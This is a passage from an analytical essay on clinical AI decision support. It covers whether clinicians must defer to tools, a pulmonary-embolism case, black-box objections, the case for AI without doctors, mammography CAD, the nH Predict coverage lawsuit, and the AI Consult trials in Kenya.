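Kempt and Nagel proposed a "rule of disagreement" in 2022, under which another physician must give a second opinion if an autonomous diagnostic system contradicts the physician in charge. They think a physician can exchange reasons and share responsibility as an equal with another physician, but not with a machine.

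### The clot and the bleeding risk

Pozzi and colleagues test these positions on a case they wrote with the help of clinical experts. A 75-year-old comes to the emergency department with sudden breathlessness, mild chest pain and a fast pulse. A scan shows a small pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung. Untreated embolisms kill as many as 30% of patients, and the standard treatment is an anticoagulant (blood thinner). But this patient has chronic kidney disease and has bled from the gut before, and clots this small may not always need treatment. The guidelines leave the choice to the doctor.

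An imaginary tool called PE-TER recommends a full dose of anticoagulant. It performs about as well as clinicians, and staff have used it routinely for more than five years. Dr Parker, an experienced doctor, would give no drug and monitor the patient closely. The patient looks stable and is worried about anticoagulants after bad experiences with them.

Strictly speaking, Bjerring and Busch's obligation doesn't apply here, because it binds a doctor only to a system that is better than she is. The kind of case Grote and Berens discuss is a closer match. But even if Parker and PE-TER are equally good on average, they may not be equally well placed to judge this patient, because Parker has examined the patient and heard the worries. According to Pozzi and colleagues, PE-TER bases its advice on stable, generally healthy patients who did best on a full dose. A patient with kidney disease and a history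 of bleeding does not fit that description. If PE-TER's advice does rest on that comparison, Parker has a specific reason to discount it, which is a much better basis than a general feeling that she knows best.

The official guidance allows Parker to overrule PE-TER, but she still has to decide whether she should. Pozzi and colleagues think the guidance also leaves too little room for compromise. Parker might, for example, be partly persuaded by the output and choose a short course of anticoagulant. Their criticism seems unfair, since a doctor who may disregard a recommendation may surely follow part of it. An option also isn't better just because it is a compromise. Parker would need a medical reason to choose a short course, because it risks a bleed for no benefit if the clot is harmless and may not be enough if the clot is dangerous.

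Pozzi and colleagues argue against seeking a second opinion because treatment can't wait and another doctor might suggest a third treatment. Delay seems less of a problem than they suggest, because Parker already plans to wait and watch. A call to a specialist might also take only ten minutes, though it might take much longer at three in the morning in a small hospital.

The rule's bigger weakness is that only disagreement triggers it. If Parker and PE-TER both overlooked the earlier bleeding and agreed on a full dose, nobody would call a colleague, and Parker would be more confident in the mistake. Pozzi and colleagues cite other researchers who call this "false confirmation". Among the 1,000 hypothetical patients, the hospital would have to find a second doctor for 220 and would still miss the 40 for whom the doctor and the tool were both wrong.

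Their own answer is to work out what the disagreement is about before deciding whose view should prevail. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* gives similar advice, adding that a second opinion makes sense when the stakes justify it. Parker could ask:

- Did PE-TER have the history of bleeding and kidney disease?
- Do she and PE-TER agree about the size and position of the clot? If not, someone should read the scan again.
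- Do they expect the same risks with and without the drug?
- If they do, are they weighing those risks differently, and what does the patient think?

Pozzi and colleagues reject a standard protocol for all disagreements because the causes vary too much. They are probably right that no rule can determine in advance which side should prevail, but a busy team can still use a fixed list of questions.

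### Priorities inside a recommendation

Suppose that Parker and PE-TER agree about every risk. In this example, with invented figures, a full dose would cut the chance of a dangerous clot over the next three months from 4% to 1% and raise the chance of a major bleed from 2% to 6%. For every 100 such patients, treatment would prevent three clots and cause four bleeds. If a clot and a bleed are equally bad, the drug does more harm than good. It is worth taking only if a clot is more than a third worse than a bleed.

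Better predictions can't show which side of that line this patient is on. A patient who has had a frightening bleed may reasonably weigh the two differently from whoever designed PE-TER. The ethicist Rosalind McDougall has raised this problem about treatment rankings in general. For example, a system may rank treatments by how long patients live, even though a particular patient would accept a shorter life with less suffering. Language models can have the same problem. According to *A Relational Framework*, a model prompted from an insurer's perspective may favour different outcomes from one prompted from the patient's, even if the clinical facts are the same.

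Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, concludes that no output, however accurate, can settle by itself what to do for a patient, because the answer also depends on what the patient values. This is a serious problem for a duty to follow recommendations, and less of one for a duty to consult predictions. If PE-TER displayed the two risks separately, Parker and the patient could weigh them themselves. Doctors have their own priorities, which patients don't always notice, but the patient can ask Parker about hers, and Parker can change her advice in response.

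### Recommendations nobody can explain

Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, argues that a doctor who can't explain a diagnosis or recommendation fails to give the care she owes, even if the tool's output is reliable. Patients who understand an upsetting diagnosis are less likely to deny it, and those who know why they need an unpleasant treatment are more likely to persist with it. Explaining also shows patients respect.

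Chan allows two exceptions. A doctor may use a black box for a patient whose outlook is so poor that the possible benefit outweighs these losses. She may also use one as a "co-pilot" if she can independently confirm its answer. If the doctor's judgement still differs from the system's answer after she has consulted a colleague, Chan thinks the doctor may follow her own judgement, or tell the patient about the difference and let the patient decide.

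The co-pilot exception works well for a diagnosis the doctor overlooked, but it doesn't suit predictions. A sepsis score is most useful when it rises hours before the patient looks ill, when the doctor can't yet confirm it. So Chan's rule would allow the alert mainly when it came too late to add much.

In 2021, Durán and Jongsma replied to such worries by arguing that a doctor can be justified in believing an output without knowing how the system produced it, if there are good indications that the system is reliable. They did not think this was enough to justify acting on the output. Holm discusses a stronger position, the Validation View, that proper validation is enough to justify using an output in decisions. Its supporters point out that medicine already relies on black boxes. For example, doctors prescribe lithium although nobody can fully explain why it works.

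The comparison with drugs is a good one, but it implies a higher standard for prediction tools than it may seem to. Doctors accept drugs whose workings they can't explain because patients did better on them in trials. Validating a prediction tool often means comparing its scores with patients' records, which is more like showing that a drug reaches the bloodstream than that it helps patients. Holm quotes supporters of the Validation View who ask for validation "showing that patient and health-care outcomes are improved". A tool that met this standard would be in much the same position as lithium, but a high area under the curve is not enough to meet it.

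Holm accepts that validation may sometimes be enough, but not when doctor and patient are supposed to decide together. In his example, from Bjerring and Busch, an opaque system recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed. Her doctor can list the side effects but can't explain why the system rates this operation as more effective than the alternatives. Few patients would agree to it based on an accuracy figure alone. But a patient who needs antibiotics within the hour may not care how the software reached its score, and *Co Reasoning and Epistemic Inequality in AI Supported Medical Decision* requires only that an explanation be available to those who want one. The black-box objection is therefore much stronger against a rule that doctors must follow a system's recommendation for surgery than against a proven sepsis alert.

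### The argument for leaving the doctor out

In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla published the JAMA viewpoint that predicts better care from AI alone, a claim that goes well beyond a duty to defer. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), they think language models already surpass physicians at gathering information, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatments and managing some chronic diseases. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some, perhaps much, of this work by 2030.

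Their evidence includes a test of OpenAI's o3 on 377 complex cases, in which the model ranked the correct diagnosis first 60% of the time. Twenty internists did so 15.9% of the time on a subset of 302 cases. On 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft system made the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians did, though the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. In a 2023 randomised trial, patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

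The paper also cites studies, including two reviews, in which adding a human to an AI that outperformed humans made the results worse or no better. In Southwick's interview *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026), Emanuel explains that the better the AI becomes, the more likely it is that a doctor who corrects it is introducing an error. For example, if a tool answers a yes-or-no question correctly for 999 of 1,000 patients and a doctor overrules it for five of them, she is wrong about at least four. This reasoning holds only if the tool is that accurate for her patients and the question has a right answer.

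The physician Robert Wachter accepts that AI will often outperform doctors when given well-chosen facts, but in an Oxford study it did much worse when lay people supplied the facts. In a reply that Wachter published in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), Emanuel and Baker-Butler object that the lay people were passing on somebody else's symptoms, and that real patients would describe their own more accurately. They also cite a study of 461 real visits in which an AI questioned patients online and then recommended treatment. The AI's recommendations were better than those of the physicians, who had access to the AI's. This study is much closer to practice than a written case, but it compares recommendations and does not show whether the patients got better.

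In the same reply, they compare keeping doctors in the loop to letting people drive cars with automatic safety features, which they say kill 70% more people than self-driving Waymo cars would. If that figure is right, it is the kind of evidence they need for their medical argument, because it measures deaths, while most of their medical evidence measures correct answers.

The viewpoint acknowledges much of this, including that most of the studies used simulated patients, that a few recent ones still found physicians as good as AI or better, and that language models can behave unpredictably when testers try to provoke errors. Emanuel blames the shortage of real-world studies partly on missing rules for regulation, liability and payment. The two authors with a financial stake are Neal Khosla, who runs Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and Vinod Khosla, who has invested in both Curai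 and OpenAI, whose model supplied some of the evidence. Their stake is a good reason to look closely at which studies they chose, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

The AMA takes the opposite view. Its chief executive, John Whyte, asked in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. Many people wouldn't, but their preference isn't evidence of whether a physician or a model would treat them better, and an association of physicians has a stake in the answer.

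Sumant Ranji, a physician, makes a stronger reply in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*. Hospitals have spent decades trying to improve care through things they can measure, and have learned that better scores don't necessarily mean better care. He points to the Kenyan trial mentioned earlier, in which better diagnoses didn't significantly reduce treatment failure. The trial supports his point about measurement but doesn't refute Emanuel, who could answer that the AI's advice didn't help patients more because clinicians were working with it. Only a trial that included AI working alone and measured patient outcomes could settle that.

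Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, writing in Annals of Internal Medicine in October 2026, accept that AI can match or beat doctors at some kinds of diagnosis. They argue that choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept, and that somebody has to answer for that choice. They believe a doctor who will answer for the result, and who expects to see the patient again, weighs the options differently from a system that faces no consequences. UVA Research News summarises their case in *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). Rodman has done unrelated work for Google.

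They are surely right that treatment often has no single correct answer. It is less clear that being answerable makes doctors choose better, since fear of blame can also lead them to order unnecessary tests. If AI alone saved more lives, some patients would gladly give up having someone to hold responsible. Parsons and Rodman add that a doctor owns a decision only if she still reasons about it and has a stake in the outcome. By that test, a doctor who approves whatever the software proposes provides neither the software's full accuracy nor the accountability meant to make up for the lost accuracy.

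### What clinicians owe when benefit is shown, unknown or not found

If good evidence shows that a tool improves the health of patients like the hospital's own, the hospital has a strong reason to adopt it. It may still decline if the tool costs too much or something else would help patients more. Staff's duty then depends on how the tool produced the benefit. If doctors in the trial read the alerts and used their judgement, the evidence supports a duty to consult the tool. A duty to follow it needs evidence that patients do better when doctors comply, and even that duty would be only a presumption. Adam Hart, the Nevada nurse who refused to give fluids to a woman with a dialysis catheter, had the kind of specific reason that should override it. The duty should also give way when a patient understands the recommendation and doesn't want the treatment.

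Clinicians have no duty to use or follow a tool if nobody knows whether it benefits patients. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* similarly argues that, under English law, statistical superiority alone can't create a duty to adopt AI. A hospital may still have a good reason to test the tool, especially if the condition is dangerous and staff often miss it.

Once an alert is on the screen, though, a doctor can't ignore it. On the surgical ward, a patient who triggers an alert has about a 30% chance of developing sepsis, compared with 5% for patients in general. The doctor has a duty to give that patient at least some thought, even if nobody has shown that installing the tool was worthwhile. A hospital that switches on an unproven tool therefore gives its staff an obligation they didn't have before.

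A small trial that finds no benefit may have missed a worthwhile one, so the benefit remains unknown. If the trial was large enough to rule out a worthwhile benefit, the missing premise is false for that tool used in that way, and the argument for a duty fails. The tool's accuracy can't support a duty on its own, because it was only a reason to expect that patients would do better. The hospital might keep the tool for another reason, such as saving staff time, but it couldn't tell a nurse that she owes it to her patients to obey the alerts.

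## How a tool with no shown benefit becomes hard to refuse

A tool often becomes compulsory through ordinary decisions about money, software and blame, while hospitals rarely tell nurses that they owe it to their patients to obey an alert. The people making these decisions may each have a sensible reason, but none of them has to show that the tool helps patients.

### How the pressure builds up

Suppose the company that supplies the 71-year-old's hospital with its record system includes the sepsis tool in an upgrade, switched on by default. The hospital would then have the tool running without anyone there having decided to adopt it, and whoever wanted to turn it off would have to explain why. Defaults like this may partly explain why predictive AI is much more common in US hospitals that use the market-leading record system, though those hospitals may also differ in size and budget.

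Next, the hospital signs a five-year contract for the tool at a fixed annual fee. Switching it off in the second year would not reduce the fee, and the manager who recommended the purchase would have to admit a mistake. To show that the purchase is working, she sets a target that staff acknowledge 95% of alerts within ten minutes. This is easy to measure, but it is not a measure of patients' health. On a ward with 135 alerts, 95 of them false, a nurse who skipped every false alert and acknowledged the rest on time would score 30%.

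The doctor has her own reason to follow an alert. If she ignores it and the patient develops sepsis, the record will show when the software warned her, whereas hardly anyone will question antibiotics that the patient didn't need. Treating is therefore safer for her even when waiting is better for the patient. A court might not agree that treating was safer for her, but she has to decide during a night shift, without legal advice. Fear of blame can influence clinicians even when it is unfounded, as the nurse Melissa Beebe's was if her hospital described its rules correctly.

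Finally, the hospital writes the response to an alert into a protocol, such as a rule that a nurse must take blood cultures after every alert. Staff then have to follow the tool, even though no one has shown that it helps patients.

American hospitals can also face financial pressure to use a tool, because insurers sometimes pay a fee each time a clinician uses a certain kind of software. Breast screening has a long record of what can happen when insurers pay this way.

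### Computer-aided detection in mammography

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marked places on a mammogram that resembled a tumour or the specks of calcium that can accompany one. The radiologist was supposed to read the image without the marks first, then display them and look again. The FDA approved the first system for mammography in 1998, and by 2002 Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, covered its use. By 2008, radiologists were using CAD for 74% of mammograms, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, a review.

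*New technologies in screening for breast cancer*, a systematic review from 2004, found only four eligible studies of CAD. An experiment from that period, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, shows why the software looked promising and why it might disappoint. Nineteen radiologists read 120 mammograms that had originally been read as normal, including 31 from women whose cancer was found before their next screening. With CAD, the radiologists identified the cancer in 42.1% of readings, up from 32.2%. But they also recalled women without cancer for more tests in 23.9% of readings, up from 16.9%. The software had marked something on 82% of the mammograms from women without cancer.

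About a quarter of the women in that experiment had cancer. In ordinary screening, closer to five in a thousand do, so a small rise in the recall rate affects far more women than a similar rise in sensitivity does.

Joshua Fenton and colleagues studied CAD in ordinary practice in a 2007 paper in the New England Journal of Medicine. They analysed 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 facilities in three US states between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities started using CAD during those years, so the researchers could compare the same facilities before and after. In a 2015 paper in JAMA Internal Medicine, Constance Lehman and colleagues compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it. At 66 facilities, 271 radiologists read these mammograms, which came from 323,973 women screened between 2003 and 2009.

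| | Without CAD | With CAD |
|---|---|---|
| **Fenton and colleagues (seven facilities, before and after)** | | |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |
| **Lehman and colleagues** | | |
| Sensitivity | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women screened | 4.1 | 4.1 |

In Fenton's study, the gain in sensitivity could easily be due to chance, but the loss of specificity could not. If both changes were real, using CAD on 20,000 mammograms would find one more cancer and produce about 600 more false alarms. Biopsies rose by about a fifth. Across all 43 facilities, the area under the curve was 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without.

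Lehman's study, which covered later years and only digital images, found no improvement on any measure with CAD. In 2007, a defender of CAD could still have argued that radiologists at the seven facilities in the earlier study were learning to use it, and that it would work better with digital images than with film. Among radiologists in Lehman's study who read some mammograms with CAD and others without, sensitivity was lower with CAD. Some of them may have relaxed when the software marked nothing, though the study can't show that.

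Neither study assigned women at random or measured deaths. The facilities that bought CAD may have differed from the others in ways the researchers couldn't fully correct for. Still, marks on an image could probably save lives only by helping radiologists find more cancers or find them sooner. The review also describes a 2011 study in which CAD increased recalls but didn't raise sensitivity or help find invasive tumours when they were smaller or at an earlier stage.

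Lehman and colleagues put the cost of CAD in the United States at more than $400 million a year. A facility might keep using it because it makes money. Suppose, for illustration, that an insurer pays $10 for each use, the facility reads 10,000 mammograms a year, and the software costs $40,000 a year. Using CAD on every mammogram then earns the facility $60,000 a year after the cost of the software, even if it finds no extra cancers. A radiologist who wants to stop using CAD has to persuade the facility to give up that money. She also has to accept the blame if she later misses a tumour that the software would have marked.

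Besides the fee, CAD probably also spread because many specialists expected the software to improve. In *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*, Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues (2008) acknowledged the debate about its effectiveness in practice but argued that it would become increasingly important if designers dealt with certain problems. That hope was reasonable at the time, but it only justified further development and testing, and by then radiologists were already using CAD on most women.

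In 2017, Medicare stopped paying separately for CAD and included it in the price of the mammogram. Radiologists could still use it, but they no longer earned anything extra for doing so. In the invented example, the software would now cost the facility $40,000 a year, so someone would have to argue for keeping it.

Newer systems use deep learning, so they learn which patterns matter from large numbers of images, while CAD relied mostly on features its designers chose. Because the technology is different, and researchers have tested some of it in large trials, CAD's results are not evidence that the newer systems fail. The history of the fee is still relevant, because an insurer could pay for a deep-learning system on equally thin evidence.

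### nH Predict and the length of a nursing stay

Many older Americans get their Medicare benefits through a private Medicare Advantage plan. After a stroke or a broken hip, they may go from hospital to a skilled nursing facility for rehabilitation, and the insurer decides how long to keep paying. UnitedHealthcare, one of the largest insurers, has used a tool called nH Predict to help manage these stays since July 2019. The tool's developer, naviHealth, joined the same corporate group in 2020. According to the complaint summarised in ThinkAdvisor's *UnitedHealth Faces Suit Over AI-Based Medicare Advantage Claim Denials* (2023), the tool predicts a discharge date by comparing a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with the records of six million other patients.

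The family of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin who had fractured his leg and ankle, is among those suing UnitedHealthcare. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that campaigns against insurers' practices, reports that the company paid for about 19 days of his rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The company accepts that it refused to cover the later care but disputes that an algorithm made the decision.

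The *Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that managers set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the days that nH Predict projected, and disciplined or dismissed employees who deviated from it. ThinkAdvisor traces the 1% figure to reporting by STAT, a health news outlet. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to every patient, staff would have almost no discretion. If it applied to the average, an employee could keep one patient longer only by sending another home sooner.

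UnitedHealth Group gives a very different account in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), which describes nH Predict as a planning aid that helps staff arrange home care or safety equipment in time. It says that care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, may approve further days but can't refuse them. Doubtful cases, it says, go to one of about 122 physicians, who apply Medicare's criteria to the individual patient without relying on the prediction. The company's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, denies outright the allegation about the 1% target and discipline.

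Even by the company's account, the prediction has some influence. Coordinators use it to help choose when to review whether a patient still needs to stay, although the company says they make the final choice of date themselves. A patient with a predicted stay of 14 days may therefore be reviewed sooner than one with a predicted stay of 25. This affects only the timing of the decision if the physician judges the case afresh, but it also affects the decision itself if the physician tends to agree with whatever prompted the review.

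| Question | Plaintiffs' allegation | UnitedHealth's answer | Court's position, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did nH Predict replace physicians in refusing coverage? | Yes | No, only physicians refuse it, and without relying on the tool | Undecided |
| Did managers hold staff to the prediction? | Yes, to within 1%, with discipline or dismissal for deviating | No | Undecided, but the company must hand over records of coordinators' evaluation, pay and discipline |
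| Did the company break its contracts with patients? | Yes, it had promised that clinical staff and physicians would decide | No | Undecided, but the claim can proceed |

The "90% error rate" often quoted for nH Predict is the plaintiffs' figure for how often an appeal overturned a refusal, according to the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered. The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 refusals, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and we wouldn't know how many of the other 99,800 refusals were wrong. Patients who appeal probably have the strongest cases. The newsletter also reports that federal investigators found a reversal rate of about 95% for appeals over skilled nursing stays in general, and 97% for requests that naviHealth had handled. Those rates suggest that insurers wrongly refuse a good deal of care, but the small difference between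 them is weak evidence against nH Predict in particular.

The rise in refusals is more suggestive. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, examined three large insurers. According to Axios (2024), the staff found that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate rose each year while the company was automating its process. A magistrate judge later cited the report as confirming that the refusal rate for care after a hospital stay had more than doubled once the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. But naviHealth brought its own reviewers and procedures as well as its software, so the timing alone can't show which of them caused the rise. The judge was deciding which documents the company had to disclose, and made no finding about what the tool did.

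In that ruling, *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company to disclose whether it designed nH Predict to replace physicians' decisions, how its internal AI board oversaw the tool and what savings it expected from acquiring naviHealth. The company doesn't have to disclose the source code or underlying data. The court had already dismissed most of the other claims in February 2025 because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining dispute is whether the company kept its written promises, including that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. A verdict for either side therefore wouldn't establish whether the predictions were accurate or helped anyone recover.

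The case is not close to trial. Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected patients, and set a trial-ready date of December 2027. In September 2026 she extended one of the earlier deadlines and told both sides to propose new dates for others (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026). Georgetown Law's list of major filings, which runs to 18 September, includes no ruling on whether the case may cover all those patients. Humana, another insurer that used naviHealth, faces a similar lawsuit.

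In June 2026 the AMA adopted a policy opposing insurers' use of autonomous or semi-autonomous AI in place of a physician's review in coverage decisions. It also calls for insurers to disclose the clinical logic, data sources and guidelines behind a refusal, and for regular audits, including after significant changes to a model. The policy doesn't bind any insurer. UnitedHealth could also argue that it already meets the first demand, since it says a physician makes every refusal. Disclosure and audits would test that claim better, especially if auditors also looked at staff targets, which the AMA's announcement doesn't mention.

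### Telling a clinical reason from a financial or defensive one

In mammography, there was a fee for using CAD software, but radiologists could ignore its marks. The alleged target for nH Predict would have made staff follow its prediction, and the insurer would have gained from shorter stays. Ending a fee can therefore reduce the first kind of pressure but not the second. Researchers compared hundreds of thousands of mammograms and found no improvement from CAD, whereas the parties to the lawsuit still disagree about what nH Predict was for. A radiologist who uses CAD also works for the patient. With nH Predict, a doctor at a nursing facility may be sure that a patient needs another week and still be unable to make the insurer pay for it.

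A financial reason for buying a tool can be a perfectly good one, as long as patients do no worse, but staff should know if it is the only one. A team that wants to know which kind of reason it has been given could ask:

- Which patient outcome should improve, and who has measured it? "Everyone else has it" is a defensive answer, and so is "we'd look bad without it".
- Would the hospital still want the tool if the fee, discount or rebate ended tomorrow?
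- Who decided to switch it on, who can switch it off, and what would the contract cost if they did?
- Would a clinician who was right to overrule the tool miss a target by doing so?
- Does anyone review the cases where staff followed the tool and it was wrong, or only those where they overruled it?
- Could the clinician give the patient the real reason for the test or treatment?

On the surgical ward, the manager could answer the fourth question by looking at her own target. If she measured how quickly patients who turned out to have sepsis got antibiotics, and how many others got antibiotics they didn't need, the nurse could skip a false alert without worsening anyone's figures. These would still be process measures, but they would no longer reward the nurse for clicking on all 135 alerts.

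## Checking whether a tool improves patients' health

The manager's better target would measure how quickly septic patients got antibiotics, but not whether more of them recovered. To find out whether more recovered, she needs evidence about every step that has to go right for the tool's output to improve a patient's health.

### From a correct alert to a healthier patient

Of 1,000 patients on the surgical ward, 50 develop sepsis and the tool flags 40 of them. The later figures in this table are invented, but they show how quickly the benefit can shrink:

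| What has to happen | On the ward | What kind of study tests it |
|---|---|---|
| The output is correct | The tool flags 40 of the 50 | An accuracy study, which compares scores with what happened to the patients |
| A clinician notices in time | Staff read 32 of the 40 alerts promptly | Records of alerts and responses, or observation on the ward |
| The decision changes | 10 of the 32 get antibiotics sooner; the other 22 were already on them | A comparison of decisions with and without the tool, preferably randomised |
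| The treatment works | 2 of the 10 avoid organ failure or death | Trials of the treatment in patients at the same stage of illness |
| The gain outweighs the harm | 2 patients benefit; 95 false alarms lead to 15 needless courses of antibiotics | A randomised trial of the tool that measures patient outcomes, including harms |

A perfect tool would flag all 50 patients, but if nothing else changed, two or three would benefit instead of two. Earlier alerts would help more patients. If they changed the treatment of 20 patients instead of 10, four would benefit.

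Accuracy studies are the easiest to do, because researchers can often run them on old records. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (Ong, Ang and colleagues, 2026) notes that comparisons of AI with human performance have been widely used to justify adopting AI, although most were retrospective or early demonstrations. A randomised trial with patient outcomes tests the whole process, from the tool's prediction to its effect on patients. If the trial finds no benefit, researchers can't tell what went wrong unless they also recorded what clinicians did. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (Jain, Wu and Wang, 2026) therefore calls for future trials to measure decisions and patient outcomes together.

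A process measure, such as time to treatment, is sometimes nearly enough to show that a tool helps patients. In one Taiwanese trial that Ong and colleagues reviewed, AI analysis of heart tracings (ECGs) cut the time to treatment for a major type of heart attack by 14 minutes. Doctors have good evidence that reopening a blocked artery sooner saves lives, so few would insist on another trial that counted deaths. A better diagnosis in a patient's notes is much weaker evidence, because it may not change the treatment, and the patient may recover anyway.

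### What a regulator's clearance shows

Clearance mostly concerns the device itself and provides little evidence about what happens once a hospital uses it. The US 510(k) route, which most AI devices have taken, requires only equivalence to an older product. For a prediction tool, the evidence may be mostly accuracy tests. Clearance can still give a hospital some reassurance, especially if the hospital can't test the software itself.

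But equivalence to an older device is evidence that a tool helps patients only if someone has shown that the older device does. The regulator also can't know how many nurses will be on duty or whether they will read the alerts. Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues described the problem in the title of their 2024 Nature Medicine paper, *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated*.

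A lack of regulatory clearance isn't evidence that a tool fails, either. Kenya's device regulator decided that the tool AI Consult was outside its remit, and researchers have since tested the tool in a randomised trial with thousands of patients. That trial is far more useful to a hospital than a certificate of equivalence would have been.

### AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree, provide most of the care. As an officer fills in the patient's record, AI Consult sends the text, without the patient's name, to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that newer models surpassed long ago. A green signal means the model flagged no concerns. The officer can open or ignore a yellow signal but has to acknowledge a red one before continuing, though she doesn't have to change her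 decision.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared care by clinicians with and without AI Consult across 39,849 visits. Penda had randomly given the tool to half of the clinicians in each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians read the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, which means one fewer visit with a treatment error in every 14.

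When Penda phoned patients about eight days after their visits, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Fewer than four in ten patients answered. Treatment errors fell by about 7 visits in 100, but the number of patients still unwell fell by only about 1 in 200. Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better within a week or so, even if their treatment wasn't ideal.

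The physicians on the panel could also judge only what the clinicians had written down. If the tool prompted an officer to record a question she had already asked, her notes would improve without any change in the patient's care. OpenAI paid for the study, chose the panel and supplied several of the authors. The reduction in errors may still be real, but these limitations are a reason to want a more independent test, with a firmer outcome than ratings of written notes.

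*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test, funded by the Gates Foundation. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the analysis. The trial was cluster-randomised, meaning the researchers randomly assigned clinical officers, rather than patients, to work with or without AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 officers between April and July 2025, and the main analysis covered 9,347 of these patients.

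The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Family physicians who didn't know which group a patient was in made the final judgement. The measure includes some clinician errors as well as patient outcomes, but it reflects patients' health much more directly than a rating of the notes does.

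Treatment failed slightly more often in the AI group (102 of 4,693 patients, or 2.2%) than in the other group (94 of 4,654, or 2.0%). But the adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), and a ratio below 1 favours AI.

### Why the two figures disagree

The adjustment compares patients within the same clinic and allows for differences between officers. This matters because the trial assigned officers at random across the whole network, and the two groups ended up unevenly spread across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and 8.6% of the other group's. The Pipeline clinic supplied 1.9% of the AI group's patients and 13% of the other group's.

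If treatment fails more often at the clinics where most of the AI patients were, the AI group can do worse overall even though AI helps at every clinic. These invented figures for two clinics produce the same 2.2% and 2.0%:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 18 of 600 failed (3.0%) | 8 of 200 failed (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 4 of 400 failed (1.0%) | 12 of 800 failed (1.5%) |
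| Both clinics | 22 of 1,000 failed (2.2%) | 20 of 1,000 failed (2.0%) |

The adjusted figure is the better guide, and it was the researchers' main analysis. But the trial had only 196 failures, and the estimate changed direction after adjustment, so it deserves some caution. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI, but this is weaker evidence than 14 independent results would be, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate toward the average for all the clinics.

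The best estimate is 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to 1 more. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, so it could easily miss a smaller one. They conclude that any benefit is probably modest, which seems right, but a modest benefit might still be worth having. The language model cost about 4 cents per patient. If it did prevent 5 failures per 1,000 patients, preventing each one would cost about $8 in model fees, before any spending on staff and software. Deaths and hospital admissions were too rare to show whether the tool affected them, with 14 patients affected in the AI group and 17 in the other.

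### Good advice that officers didn't follow

The expert panel compared 2,000 visits and again rated the AI group's work more highly. The odds that the notes contained an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. But when the researchers checked some specific decisions, they found no clear difference in whether feverish patients got antibiotics correctly, whether officers prescribed malaria drugs wrongly, or whether officers diagnosed and treated high blood pressure. Some of these comparisons were small, so the researchers could have missed real improvements.

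The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated the advice as definitely safe and appropriate in 49.4% of cases, mostly so in 42.4%, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice to be justified in 28.4% of cases.

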